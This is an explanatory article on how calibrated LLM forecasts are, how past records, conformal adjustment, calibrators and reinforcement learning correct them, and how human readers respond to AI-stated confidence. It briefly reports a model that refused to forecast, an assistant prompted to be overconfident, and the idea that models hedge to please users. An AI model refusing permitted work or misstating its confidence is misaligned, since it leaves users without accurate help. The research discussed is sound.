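Users often ask for cruxes by asking the model what would change its mind. *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries* (Mayne, Kearns and colleagues, 2025) tested a simple version of this question on seven models. In one task, the model predicted whether a house cost more than $1.5 million from its floor area and the number of bedrooms, bathrooms and floors. The model then changed these details to try to reverse its answer, and the researchers gave the changed description to the same model in a new conversation.

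The changes OpenAI's o3 proposed always reversed its answer, but they were far larger than necessary. When it had to describe a house worth more than $1.5 million, 46% of the time it chose the largest house the data allowed. When the prompt asked for the smallest change that would work, o3's changes reversed its answer only about 40% of the time, and Llama 3.3 70B's did so 15% of the time. These models are now old, and nobody seems to have repeated the test on forecasts, but the reasons a model gives for why its forecast could be wrong can have the same two faults. "A deep recession would change this forecast" is probably true but tells the reader little. "Unemployment above 4.6% would change this forecast" is more useful if it's true, but the model may be unable to predict whether it is.

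A reader can check whether a forecast depends on the risk a model names without waiting for the outcome. The reader gives the model the same evidence in a new conversation, adds that the risk has occurred, and asks for a forecast. Suppose a model gives Frontier a 10% chance of bankruptcy and names the loss of a credit line as the main risk. If the forecast rises only to 12% when the prompt says the credit line is gone, it depends little on that risk. A rise to 60% would show that the credit line does affect the forecast, although the model could still be wrong about how much it matters to Frontier.

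A risk's importance also depends on how likely it is. If losing the credit line would raise the chance of bankruptcy from 10% to 60%, finding out whether the loss will happen gives about 0.14 bits of information about bankruptcy when the loss has a 10% chance, but only 0.02 bits when it has a 2% chance. Asking for both the probability of each risk and the forecast if it happens lets a reader sort the risks by how much each is worth checking.

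## Correcting stated confidence with past results, repeated answers and training

Once enough of a model's forecasts have resolved, users can measure how far off its stated confidence was and adjust its next forecasts accordingly. Developers can also train a model to state better probabilities. Both approaches work well on questions similar to those used for the correction or training. On other questions the gains shrink, and a simple correction can even make calibration worse. Most of the improvement is in calibration, but averaging repeated answers can also improve discrimination.

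### Order-of-magnitude questions

A Fermi question asks for a rough estimate of something nobody has measured, such as how many pennies it would take to cover Pennsylvania. The answer is given as a power of ten, in this case 10^13. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues built a test called FermiEval from 1,000 Fermi questions from Science Olympiad, an American school competition. They used half the questions to work out corrections and the other half for testing. They tested small models, including GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku.

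The models' 99% intervals contained the answer only about 65% of the time, and this share barely rose as the requested confidence level increased. GPT-4o-mini's intervals contained 63% of the answers at the 90% level, 59% at 95% and 64% at 99%.

The answer format may partly explain this. Both ends of an interval had to be whole powers of ten, so widening it meant moving at least one end by a factor of ten. On QuantSightBench, where models could choose any number, they did widen their intervals at higher confidence levels, though not enough.

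### A slice of the model's belief

Epstein and colleagues propose an explanation they call a perception tunnel. Suppose a model's evidence justifies a certain spread of possible answers. According to the hypothesis, the model uses only a slice of that spread each time it answers, and treats the slice as the whole. The slice holds a share b of the total probability, and its position varies at random from one answer to the next.

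Picture the spread as 100 equally likely values in order of size, and let b be 0.6. Each answer then draws on 60 neighbouring values. For a 90% interval, the model cuts off the lowest 5% and the highest 5% of the slice, which is three values at each end, and 54 remain. If the full spread is right, the true answer will be among those 54 values 54% of the time. In general:

coverage = b × requested level

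With b = 0.6, a 99% interval covers 59%, and no request can push coverage above 60%. (One line of the paper's appendix divides by b instead of multiplying, which would give a 90% interval an impossible coverage of 150%.)

If the hypothesis is right, a user can also correct the intervals without knowing b, by asking the same question in many separate rollouts and combining the ends of the intervals. In the example, the slice can start anywhere in the lowest 40% of the spread, so after the cut of three values, the lower end of the interval is equally likely to fall anywhere between the 3% and 43% quantiles of the full spread. The 5% quantile of all these lower ends is 5% of the way along that range, at 3 + 0.05 × 40 = 5. This matches the 5% quantile of the full spread, which is the correct lower end for a 90% interval.

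The same sum works for any b. With α = 0.1 for a 90% interval, the cut at the bottom of the slice is α/2 × b, and 5% of the distance the slice can move is α/2 × (1 − b):

α/2 × b + α/2 × (1 − b) = α/2

By the same reasoning, the 95% quantile of the upper ends is the 95% quantile of the full spread. With 100 rollouts, the user would take roughly the fifth-lowest lower end and the fifth-highest upper end. Taking the medians instead would leave coverage at 54%, because the median lower end is at the 23% quantile and the median upper end is at the 77% quantile.

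Epstein and colleagues didn't test the hypothesis directly. They describe a related method that samples many answers to each question, but didn't run it because of the cost. Their evidence is the levelling off itself. With b = 0.65, the formula predicts coverage of 59%, 62% and 64% at the three levels, close to GPT-4o-mini's 63%, 59% and 64%. But GPT-4o-mini's figures are just as consistent with a model that ignores the requested level.

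There is also some evidence against it. If each rollout used a different slice, repeated numerical answers would vary a lot, but according to the survey by Xu et al., they vary little. If every rollout uses much the same slice, combining them won't recover the missing tails. A user could easily check this by asking one question 20 times and looking at how much the lower ends of the intervals vary.

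One result suggests that models' internal probabilities are more spread out than the intervals they state. Epstein and colleagues built intervals from the probabilities that GPT-4o-mini assigned to each possible power of ten as its next word. At the 90% level, coverage rose from 63% to 85%, but the intervals were worse overall, with the interval score rising from 27.9 to 33.3 (lower is better). At the 99% level, coverage rose from 64% to 90% and the score improved from 238 to 191.

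### Conformal adjustment

A more dependable correction ignores the cause of the overconfidence and uses only the record. Statisticians call it conformal prediction. For 90% intervals it works like this:

1. Collect resolved questions for which the model gave 90% intervals. Suppose there are 99.
2. For each question, measure how far the outcome fell outside the interval. If it fell inside, record the distance to the nearer end as a negative number.
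3. Sort the 99 numbers from lowest to highest and take the 90th. The rank is the target level times one more than the number of questions, rounded up if necessary: 0.9 × (99 + 1) = 90.
4. Move both ends of every new interval outwards by that amount.

Suppose the misses are measured as ratios, because the questions have different units, and the 90th miss is a factor of 1.3. The silver interval of 100 to 140 million ounces then becomes 77 to 182 million. If the 90th number is negative, the model's intervals were too wide, and the correction narrows them.

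If nothing distinguishes the new question from the 99 old ones, its miss is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when all the misses are sorted from smallest to largest. In 90 of those places, it is no larger than the 90th old miss, so the widened interval contains the outcome. This doesn't depend on a bell curve or on how the model made its intervals.

The method needs at least nine resolved questions at the 90% level, where the correction with nine is the largest of the nine numbers. At the 99% level, it needs at least 99. The guaranteed coverage is an average over all the sets of past questions the user might have had. With one particular set of 99 questions, the true coverage of the widened intervals will typically be within about three points of 90%.

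On FermiEval, the adjustment brought coverage close to the target for all the main models. These are the average interval scores for three of them (lower is better):

| Requested level | Before adjustment | After adjustment | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 29.3 | 21.9 | 25% |
| 95% | 59.5 | 43.0 | 28% |
| 99% | 292.7 | 118.8 | 59% |

The 54% reduction given in the paper's abstract matches GPT-4o-mini's result at the 99% level, where its score fell from 238 to 109, but it doesn't match any of these averages. The reduction is largest at that level because each power of ten by which the answer misses a 99% interval adds 200 to the score, compared with 20 for a 90% interval.

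The corrected intervals may still be of little use. An average score of 293 when about 35% of the intervals miss means those intervals missed by an average of roughly four powers of ten, or a factor of 10,000. To contain 99% of the answers, every interval has to be wide enough for errors even larger than that. The 59% reduction therefore doesn't mean the models have become good at estimating, and their central estimates haven't changed.

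The adjustment also widens every interval by the same amount, whether the interval was already wide enough or far too narrow, so it doesn't help the reader see which forecasts are less reliable.

### When the next questions are different

The guarantee depends on the new question being interchangeable with the old ones, and forecasting questions often aren't. The user may move to a new subject or a longer horizon, the company may replace the model, or the world may become less predictable. If errors follow a bell curve and become twice as large, intervals that used to contain 90% of outcomes will contain 59%.

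A correction learned from one kind of question may not work on another. Claude Opus 4.6's intervals came much closer to their target on economics experiments than on news questions, and the models that Renda and colleagues tested were overconfident about company funding but too cautious about pay. A correction learned from the funding questions would have made the pay intervals worse.

The guarantee of correct average coverage doesn't extend to rare extreme events, as Xu et al. point out, and those are the cases that matter most.

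Grouping past questions by subject and horizon gives a closer match to the new question but leaves fewer questions in each group. A model has no resolved questions with the same horizon as a forecast about 2040.

### Adjusting yes/no probabilities

For yes/no forecasts, the usual correction is a curve that turns each stated probability into a new one. In *AIA Forecaster*, Alur, Stadie and colleagues use a form of Platt scaling, which works on the odds. Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't:

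new odds = (old odds)^√3

A forecast of 60% has odds of 1.5. Raising 1.5 to the power √3, or about 1.73, gives 2.02, which is a probability of 67%. The same calculation changes 80% to 92% and leaves 50% unchanged. A power below 1 would move forecasts towards 50% instead.

The correction, which used a power of √3 taken from earlier theoretical work, improved the Brier score from 0.1140 to 0.1076 on a set of ForecastBench questions. Fitting the power to other questions in the same set gave a slightly better score of 0.1071. Fitting it to an older benchmark gave 0.1104, about half the improvement.

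This correction pushes forecasts closer to 0% or 100%, despite so much evidence of overconfidence. Alur and colleagues argue that models hedge, perhaps because companies train them to please users, and may give 60% when the true chance is 85%. But they applied the correction to averages of ten forecasts, and averaging makes forecasts too cautious. Suppose ten rollouts each find a different piece of good evidence and each give a forecast of 70%. Together, the evidence justifies more than 70%, but the average is still 70%. The superforecasters' combined forecasts would also have scored best with almost the same power, 1.72, even though no company trained the superforecasters to hedge.

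Later work from the same laboratory supports this. When Yuan and colleagues applied the power √3 to what were apparently single forecasts by GPT-5.1, the Brier score got 1.7% worse. A user should therefore fit the correction to the past results of the exact system in use, including any averaging, rather than copy a number fitted to another system.

### A small model that corrects a large one

A correction curve changes every 80% forecast in the same way, whatever the question. Dai, Teehan and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLMs with Human Uncertainty*, built a calibrator that also reads the question. The calibrator, a language model with one billion parameters (tiny by current standards), takes a question and a larger model's forecast and produces a distribution over possible probabilities of the event. The mean of this distribution is the corrected forecast, and its spread indicates how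 uncertain that forecast is.

The distribution is a mixture of beta distributions, a standard family for quantities between 0 and 1. A beta distribution has two parameters, a and b, and:

mean = a / (a + b)

variance = mean × (1 − mean) / (a + b + 1)

With a = 30 and b = 20, the mean is 60% and the standard deviation is 7 points. With a = 3 and b = 2, the mean is still 60% but the standard deviation is 20 points. The calibrator can't learn which spread is right from outcomes alone, because both distributions give the event the same 60% chance. The researchers therefore also trained it to match human forecasts, using the spread of individual forecasts on Metaculus and the movement of prices on Polymarket.

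They trained it on 7,824 questions that resolved before April 2025 and tested it on 1,614 that resolved between August 2025 and January 2026. The table compares it with Platt scaling and with averaging repeated forecasts, three for Claude and ten for Qwen. AUC is the area under the ROC curve.

| | Claude Sonnet 4: Brier score | Calibration error | AUC | Qwen3-32B: Brier score | Calibration error | AUC |
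|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One forecast | 0.146 | 0.104 | 0.723 | 0.158 | 0.111 | 0.661 |
| Average of repeated forecasts | 0.143 | 0.100 | 0.736 | 0.143 | 0.097 | 0.700 |
| Platt scaling | 0.129 | 0.034 | 0.723 | 0.142 | 0.079 | 0.661 |
| Calibrator | 0.125 | 0.027 | 0.742 | 0.133 | 0.046 | 0.686 |

The single forecasts were overconfident, so here the corrections made them more cautious. For Claude, Platt scaling achieved about four fifths of the calibrator's gain with only two fitted numbers. It can't improve discrimination, because its curve always rises, which keeps the forecasts in the same order. For Qwen, averaging greatly improved discrimination but left most of the calibration error. Platt scaling and averaging therefore complement each other, and *AIA Forecaster* uses both.

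Much of what the calibrator learned was about the questions rather than about Claude. When it saw only the question, without a forecast, its Brier score was 0.140, better than Claude's uncorrected 0.146. A small model that had learned how often different kinds of question resolve yes on these platforms could therefore beat a much stronger model that hadn't. Claude's forecast still added information, mainly by improving discrimination.

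The spread of the calibrator's distribution also tracked the size of the errors more closely than the stated confidence of Claude or the other models did. This could give some meaning to a range around a probability, such as "60%, give or take 10". But forecasts near 50% have larger squared errors even when they're perfectly calibrated, and the variance formula tends to give them a wider spread, which may explain part of the relationship. Comparing forecasts with the same mean but different spreads would show whether the spread tracks errors beyond this effect.

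### Checking forecasts against each other

A consistency check compares a model's forecasts for related events, so unlike a correction from past results, it doesn't require resolved questions. *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters* (Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues, 2025) measures contradictions by the profit a trader could make from them. If a model gives the Democrats and the Republicans each a 60% chance of winning an election, a trader could sell it a ticket on each party for 60 cents that pays $1 if that party wins. The trader collects $1.20 and pays out at most $1, and so makes at least 20 cents whoever wins.

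Researchers tested about a dozen forecasters built from models such as GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1-preview. More consistent forecasters generally had better Brier scores. On questions from forecasting platforms, the correlation reached 0.92 for a check on conditional probabilities (the chance of one event if another happens). Other checks were poor guides to accuracy. For a check that the probabilities of an event and its opposite added up to 100%, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions but −0.36 on questions generated from news.

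These correlations can help a user compare forecasters on questions about 2028, when waiting for outcomes is impractical, but they don't show that removing a forecaster's contradictions makes it more accurate. A forecaster who answers 50% to everything would pass several of the consistency checks. Paleka and colleagues replaced GPT-4o-mini's contradictory forecasts with the nearest consistent ones by their measure. The forecasts became more consistent on the rules the researchers enforced, but neither accuracy nor consistency on other rules reliably improved.

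The newer experiment by Yuan and colleagues supports this. They rewarded their model partly for consistency, and training improved its Brier score by 9%. Training without that reward improved the score just as much, by 9.7%, but left far more contradictions. Making the smallest changes needed for consistency did improve the score by 3%, but this may be a form of averaging, because combining the forecast for an event with the forecast for its opposite is much like averaging two rollouts.

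Readers can still use contradictions to spot forecasts that depend on the wording. When Yuan and colleagues asked GPT-5.1 about the opposite of each event, its Brier score was 0.176 instead of 0.152. A consistent forecaster would have scored the same on both, because its probabilities for an event and its opposite would add up to 100%. Asking a question both ways is an easy test, and a total far from 100% is a reason to trust neither answer very much.

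### Rewarding honest probabilities

Developers can build the correction into the model through reinforcement learning. The model answers each training question several times, a formula assigns each answer a reward, and training makes answers with higher rewards more likely. If the reward depends only on whether the answer is right, expressing doubt does not raise the reward.

For a yes/no forecast, the natural reward is the Brier score with its sign reversed. Because the score is proper, the average reward is highest when the stated probability equals the true one.

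Questions with many possible answers need more care, because the model chooses both the answer and the confidence. If the reward were only the reversed Brier score of that confidence, the model could give an answer that is certainly wrong, state 0% confidence and get a perfect reward of zero. Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, solve this by adding a point for a correct answer:

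reward = c − (q − c)²

Here c is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and q is the stated confidence. If the answer has a chance p of being right and the model states q = p, the expected reward is p − p(1 − p) = p². This rises with p, so the model does best by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating that answer's true chance.

Replacing the Brier part with another proper score can make a deliberately wrong answer score higher than an honest one. One example is the logarithmic score, which is the natural logarithm of the probability given to what happened. With this score, an answer that has a 50% chance of being right, stated with 50% confidence, earns 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer with 0% confidence earns zero. The logarithmic penalty has no limit, so it can outweigh the point for being right. This problem doesn't arise for yes/no forecasts,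 because the model can't choose which event to forecast.

Damani and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several paragraphs. They then tested it on HotpotQA and six other question sets.

| | HotpotQA: accuracy | Calibration error | Six other sets: accuracy | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
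| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 53.3% | 0.40 |
| Reward for right answers only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 53.9% | 0.46 |
| Same model, confidence from a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 53.9% | 0.24 |
| Reward for right answers and calibration | 62.1% | 0.03 | 56.2% | 0.21 |

On HotpotQA, the stated confidence of the model rewarded only for right answers was no better than chance at separating right answers from wrong ones (AUC 0.50). Its calibration error of 0.37 equals its share of wrong answers, so it must have stated almost complete confidence nearly every time. With the combined reward, the AUC rose to 0.69, so confidence also became better at separating right answers from wrong ones. On the other question sets, the confidence of the model trained with the combined reward was still off by 21 points on average, half the error before training.

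### Training on forecasts

Forecasts are harder to learn from than trivia, because a good forecast often gets a bad reward. In *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future*, Turtel, Franklin and colleagues (2025) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on Polymarket questions, with recent headlines in the prompt and the reversed Brier score as the reward. They tested it on 1,265 later questions.

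| | Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.215 | 0.089 |
| Trained on 10,000 questions, one forecast | 0.199 | 0.067 |
| Trained on 110,000 questions, seven forecasts combined | 0.190 | 0.062 |
| OpenAI's o1 | 0.202 | 0.093 |
| Polymarket price | 0.151 | 0.043 |

Training made a small model at least as accurate as o1 and better calibrated, though the market's forecasts were still much better. Even a perfectly calibrated model would show a calibration error of about 0.03 on this many questions, so the remaining miscalibration is smaller than the measured error.

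A proper score isn't enough if the training method distorts it. GRPO, a common method, divides the rewards for each question by their standard deviation. Suppose an event has a true chance of 90%, and two rollouts forecast 90% and 99%. The 99% forecast scores 0.01 more than the other if the event happens and 0.17 less if it doesn't, so the 90% forecast scores higher on average. But after the division, whichever forecast scored higher gets +1 and the other gets −1, regardless of the margin. The 99% forecast therefore gets +1 nine times out of ten, and training pushes the model towards 99%.

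Turtel and colleagues observed this. With the division, 39% of the forecasts were below 10% or above 90%, many of them exactly 0 or 100%, compared with 8% without it. They therefore left the division out of their final versions.

Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning To Predict the Future*, studied questions without a fixed list of answers, such as who would become Ukraine's prime minister. Language models wrote about 52,000 of them from news articles. With the same reward as Damani and colleagues used, the trained model answered "Unknown" about 40% of the time. In theory a guess scores higher than "Unknown" under that reward, but only barely, since an answer with a 5% chance of being right scores an average of 0.05² = 0.0025. Adding another point for correct answers raises this average to 0.0525, and "Unknown" fell to about 4% of answers. A reward for accuracy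 alone led to poor calibration.

The resulting model, OpenForecaster-8B, had a better Brier score than the much larger GPT-OSS-120B on 302 open-ended questions from May to August 2025. Its calibration also improved on general tests of knowledge and reasoning. Its forecasts for events up to 2028 became more consistent, although the reward didn't measure consistency.

Newer work tries to improve the source of the reward. *FutureWorld* (2026) trains agents on a live stream of questions, has them search for evidence themselves, and rewards them when the events resolve. It also describes a 120-billion-parameter model that improved notably on Metaculus questions after training with a Brier reward on about 10,000 resolved questions.

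Waiting for outcomes is slow, so *Belief-State Management Meets Rubric Rewards for Agentic Forecasting* (2026) has another language model grade the forecaster's work against a rubric. One of its trained agents had a Brier score of 0.160 on Polymarket questions, a reported 0.026 worse than the market price. Unlike outcomes, grades are available immediately and can reward a good forecast that happened to fail, but they can also reward reasoning that only looks careful.

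### Training or correcting from outside

The calibrator study also compared its method with forecasters that others had trained. On questions from Metaculus and Polymarket, where the calibrator itself had learned, it improved Qwen3-8B's Brier score from 0.185 to 0.137. OpenForecaster-8B, which is the same model after training on forecasts, scored 0.157. The harder test used 3,208 questions from Kalshi, a platform that none of the corrections had learned from:

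| On Kalshi questions | Qwen3-32B: Brier score | Calibration error | Qwen3-8B: Brier score | Calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.238 | 0.097 | 0.258 | 0.116 |
| Platt scaling | 0.251 | 0.148 | 0.258 | 0.146 |
| Version trained on forecasts | 0.258 | 0.159 | 0.244 | 0.093 |
| Calibrator | 0.228 | 0.059 | 0.235 | 0.061 |

Platt scaling had improved calibration on the original platforms but made it worse here. Training the 32-billion-parameter model also made calibration worse, although the trained model had done very well on the original platforms. This is probably because the corrections are partly fitted to how often events happen on a platform, and that rate differs between platforms. The calibrator held up best, perhaps because it takes each question as input.

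The comparison doesn't settle whether training or outside correction is better, because the methods learned from different questions and different amounts of data. Xu et al. call for testing both with the same data, model and computing budget. Otherwise, they warn, training may get credit for fixing a distortion that a simpler calibrator could have removed.

Most users can't retrain a commercial model, but they can record its forecasts and the outcomes, fit a correction to the older forecasts and test it on the newer ones before relying on it. The test matters because someone who had checked Platt scaling only on the original platforms would have expected it to help on Kalshi too.

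## How readers use stated confidence and failure accounts

Even a well-corrected probability is useless as a check if readers ignore or misread it. In experiments, people who see a model's stated confidence tend to become more confident themselves, even when the model is badly overconfident. Explanations often make people surer without making them more accurate. Showing people reasons an answer could be wrong has helped those who trusted an AI a lot, but only on science questions and medical diagnoses. No published experiment seems to have tested how readers use a failure account shown beside an AI forecast.

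### Readers adopt the model's confidence

In *Large Language Models are overconfident and amplify human bias*, Sun, Li and colleagues (2025) gave 1,161 people ten yes/no questions each, which required reasoning from facts. People answered each question and stated the probability that their answer was right. They could then revise both. One group revised without help, another saw a model's answer, and a third saw the answer and the model's confidence in it. The models were GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.1.

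| Group | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Own confidence before | Own confidence after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No model output | 64.8% | 65.2% | 68.1% | 69.2% |
| Model's answer | 63.0% | 69.0% | 66.7% | 77.7% |
| Model's answer and confidence | 62.4% | 69.9% | 68.5% | 84.5% |

Compared with having no help, seeing the AI's answer increased people's overconfidence by 4.2 points, and seeing the answer with the AI's stated confidence increased it by 7.6 points. Adding the stated confidence did not significantly improve accuracy, so its main effect was to make people more confident.

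The models' confidence was informative. Answers with more than 90% confidence were right 77 to 80% of the time, while less confident ones were right about 51% of the time, no better than a coin toss. But a reader who sees "85%" can't tell that such answers are right only about 51% of the time. On these less confident answers, people became no more accurate, and their overconfidence rose by 13 points when they weren't shown the model's confidence and 16 points when they were. Correcting the stated confidence based on past answers could have given readers the right number, but Sun and colleagues didn't test that.

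All three models were overconfident by 15 to 26 points on these questions. Copying the confidence of a well-calibrated forecasting agent would do much less harm.

An AI's confidence can influence people's own confidence even after they stop using it. In *As Confidence Aligns* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2025), 270 people predicted incomes in 40 cases alone, then 40 with an AI, then 40 alone again. Their confidence moved towards the AI's and stayed closer to it in the last 40 cases. Telling people immediately whether each decision was right weakened the effect, but forecasts can rarely be checked that quickly.

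### What readers infer from the text

Readers often see no numerical confidence and have to judge an answer from its wording. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) asked 301 people to read an explanation from GPT-3.5, PaLM 2 or GPT-4o and estimate the probability that the model's answer was right.

The models' internal probabilities for their answers separated right answers from wrong ones fairly well, with an area under the ROC curve of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations did only slightly better than guessing, at 0.59 to 0.60. They also overestimated the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions.

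Longer explanations made readers more confident. For GPT-3.5, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34, while the shortest gave only the answer and a phrase such as "I am not sure". The long explanations did not help readers tell right answers from wrong ones any better (0.54) than the shortest ones did (0.57). A long failure account might therefore make a forecast look more thorough and increase readers' confidence in it.

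Readers trusted answers with "I am not sure" least, those with "I am somewhat sure" more, and those with "I am sure" most. When Steyvers and colleagues analysed only the cases in which the phrase matched the model's internal confidence, readers' estimates were better calibrated and better distinguished correct answers from incorrect ones than with ordinary explanations.

However, their own answers to the multiple-choice questions did not improve. Across these experiments, people who rejected the model's answer were right 33% of the time, while the model was right 39% of the time on the same questions. These people knew too little to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. Knowing that a forecast is doubtful helps readers who can act on that doubt, for example by searching further, waiting or buying insurance.

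### Explanations and counterarguments

Explanations that support an answer can make people follow wrong answers as well as right ones. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), people relied more on the AI when they saw explanations, largely because they accepted more of its wrong predictions, and their accuracy hardly changed. In one task in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), explanations increased people's confidence but not their accuracy. People were right about 50% of the time after seeing the AI's prediction, although the researchers had told them that the AI was right about 76% of the time. On LSAT questions, however, explanations worked better than showing the AI's predicted probabilities.

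*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025) also found that explanations increase reliance on wrong answers, but less so when the explanation contradicts itself. This is a reason to show readers where rollouts disagree instead of combining them into one consistent account.

*Adjust for Trust* (Srinivasan and Thomason, 2025) came closest to testing a failure account. Members of the public answered science questions and doctors diagnosed patients, with 30 problems per person. For each problem, they decided alone, saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and decided again. They then learned the right answer and rated their trust in the AI out of 10. GPT-4o had written one or two reasons why each possible answer might be wrong. One group never saw these reasons, another always saw them, and a third saw them only when their trust was above 8.

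In this experiment, doctors who disagreed with a wrong AI diagnosis switched to it 26% of the time when their trust in the AI was high, compared with 8% when it was lower. Some people saw reasons the AI could be wrong, but only when their trust was high. At those times, they switched to wrong answers 10 to 23% less often, and their final accuracy improved by 8 to 20%.

Showing the reasons every time helped less. When the AI was overconfident and people trusted it highly, they did worse if they always saw reasons than if they saw none. Srinivasan and Thomason suspect that people who always see reasons stop reading them closely. A user who adds "explain how you could be wrong" to every prompt is in the same position. Each group had only 20 to 30 people, though, so the comparison needs repeating.

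Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down. On the science questions, a forced ten-second pause without any reasons also made people with high trust less likely to accept wrong answers. Because GPT-4o had written objections to both right and wrong answers, readers had to judge which objections were serious. Judging this is harder with forecasts, since the weak points a model lists in advance often differ from the ones that determine whether its forecasts are right.

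### Intervals beside a forecast

Adding an interval makes people more likely to follow a forecast. Gaertig and Simmons (2023), in *Are People More or Less Likely to Follow Advice*, ran 12 experiments with 17,615 people, mostly on sports results. People made a prediction and then saw one from an adviser, usually a statistical model. Some saw only a best guess, such as 45 points in total. Others also saw an interval, such as a 75% chance of between 30 and 60 points. In 11 of the 12 experiments, people who saw the interval followed the adviser more, though the difference was not always statistically significant.

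The effect didn't depend on the quality of the advice or on whether people knew the adviser's past results. An interval can therefore lead readers to trust a forecast more than its accuracy justifies.

It also didn't depend on whether readers saw a narrow 75% interval or a wide 95% one. Both intervals described the same uncertainty, so a sensible reader would have treated them alike, and the result doesn't show that readers ignore width. A better test would keep the confidence level at 90% and vary the width.

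The effect is less consistent outside the laboratory. *Missing Pieces* (2024) studied gig drivers who used a tool that estimated their earnings. The different ways of showing uncertainty had no uniform effect on the drivers' trust in the tool or their reliance on it, although the researchers had expected ranges to reduce both.

### Assistants for human forecasters

*AI-Augmented Predictions* (Schoenegger, Park and colleagues, 2024) gave 991 people AI assistants to use while forecasting six quantities for December 2023, such as the number of migrants reaching Europe by sea. Two of the assistants were GPT-4 Turbo with different prompts. One prompt described good forecasting practice, including intervals and the best arguments for and against each estimate. The other instructed the model to be overconfident and neglect base rates. A control group had an older, weaker model that refused to forecast.

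| Assistant | Average error, all six questions | Average error, without the Bitcoin question | Average of median errors, without the Bitcoin question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused to forecast | 0.89 | 0.67 | 0.15 |
| Built to forecast well | 0.68 | 0.40 | 0.11 |
| Built to be overconfident | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.28 |

Across all six questions, both GPT-4 assistants reduced the average error by about a quarter, with no significant difference between them. The question about Bitcoin's computing power distorted this result, because many people seem to have confused the number with Bitcoin's price. Without that question, the good assistant reduced the error by 41% and the overconfident one by 29%. Schoenegger and colleagues decided to leave the question out only after seeing the data, so the evidence for a difference between the assistants is tentative.

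In the last column, the overconfident assistant lowered the average error but almost doubled the median error. It probably steered some people away from very wrong numbers while pulling the typical forecaster towards its own bad estimates. When asked directly, it overestimated the migrant arrivals by 471%, while the good assistant overestimated them by 20%.

This experiment can't show whether intervals and counterarguments help readers, because the good assistant also had better estimates. It also measured people's accuracy but not their confidence.

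People tend to move a little more than halfway to an AI's forecast. *Strategic Advice in the Age of Personal AI* (2026) estimates that people gave a weight of 0.65 to forecasts from an "enterprise" AI and 0.55 to forecasts from a "personal" one. With a weight of 0.65, someone who first guesses 100 and then sees an AI forecast of 200 ends at 165.

How people use an AI may also affect the accuracy of their forecasts. In a pilot by Ming (2026), *Human Capital, Not Model Benchmarks, Predicts Hybrid Intelligence in Forecasting*, people forecast Polymarket questions. Those without AI had an average Brier score of 0.147, and the AI models alone scored 0.055. Nine people who used an AI to check a guess they had already made scored 0.317, worse than answering 50% to everything. Another nine, who reasoned back and forth with the AI and looked for events that could change the outcome, scored 0.038.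 But Ming sorted people into these groups afterwards, so better forecasters may have used the AI differently to begin with.

### Whether readers use a track record

Evidence is mixed on whether knowing how often an AI has been right changes how far people follow it, as it should. In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), researchers told some of the 377 participants how accurate an AI was and how often it made each recommendation. This group showed the same patterns as participants without that information. For example, both groups changed their beliefs most when the AI contradicted a strong view. *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments* (2025) tested the hypothesis that people follow a lie-detecting AI more as its confidence rises, but only if the AI is accurate. The results only partly supported it.

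A track record can still be a better guide than the reasoning behind a single forecast. *Measuring Judgment Quality in Natural-Language Explanations* (2026) took 30 human forecasts per question from forecasting tournaments and kept the best ten or twenty by various measures. Choosing forecasts by the forecaster's past accuracy improved the combined forecast more than choosing them by the quality of the written rationale, which helped little.

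Readers can also disregard a forecaster's track record when they dislike its forecast. A writer at Astral Codex Ten asked FutureSearch's AI whether the rate of colds in the US would halve by 2040. It answered 7%, a second AI said 8.8%, and a human superforecaster said 5 to 10%, and the writer found this agreement encouraging. But when the same two AIs put the chance of a US-China treaty to slow AI at only 1% and 2.2%, the writer, who belongs to a movement working for such a treaty, decided that the question was probably outside their competence. That may be right, since AI forecasters are unproven on such questions, but the writer admits that dismissing the forecasts looks bad.

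### A reader's check, worked through

Suppose a factory manager asks an AI how many machines customers will order next quarter. The AI forecasts 1,000, with a 90% interval of 900 to 1,100. Each machine needs a special part that the manager must buy now. A leftover part costs $5 to store, while a missing one delays a delivery and costs $95. Buying one more part saves money on average if the chance of needing it is above 5%.

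If the upper end of a 90% interval for demand is 1,100 parts, a manager who trusts the interval buys 1,100, because demand should exceed that number only 5% of the time.

The manager also has a record of 40 similar forecasts by the same system. Its 90% intervals contained the outcome 30 times, or 75%, which is about three standard errors too low. On a bell curve, such intervals must be 43% wider to reach 90%, so the upper end moves to 1,143. (A conformal adjustment would correct the interval without assuming a bell curve.) If the record is a fair guide, these are the results:

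| What the manager uses | Parts bought | Chance of running out | Expected cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Central forecast only | 1,000 | 50% | $3,470 |
| Interval as stated | 1,100 | 13% | $1,040 |
| Interval corrected with the record | 1,143 | 5% | $900 |

According to the failure account, orders could be higher if a competitor's factory stays closed after a fire, and lower if the economy weakens.

The manager can check the first risk. In new conversations, the AI forecasts 1,090 orders if the factory stays closed and 970 if it reopens, and it gives a 25% chance that the factory stays closed. These numbers fit the original forecast, since 0.25 × 1,090 + 0.75 × 970 = 1,000. A call to a shared supplier may reveal whether the factory will reopen. With the same safety margin of 143, the manager would buy 1,233 parts if the factory stays closed and 1,113 if it reopens.

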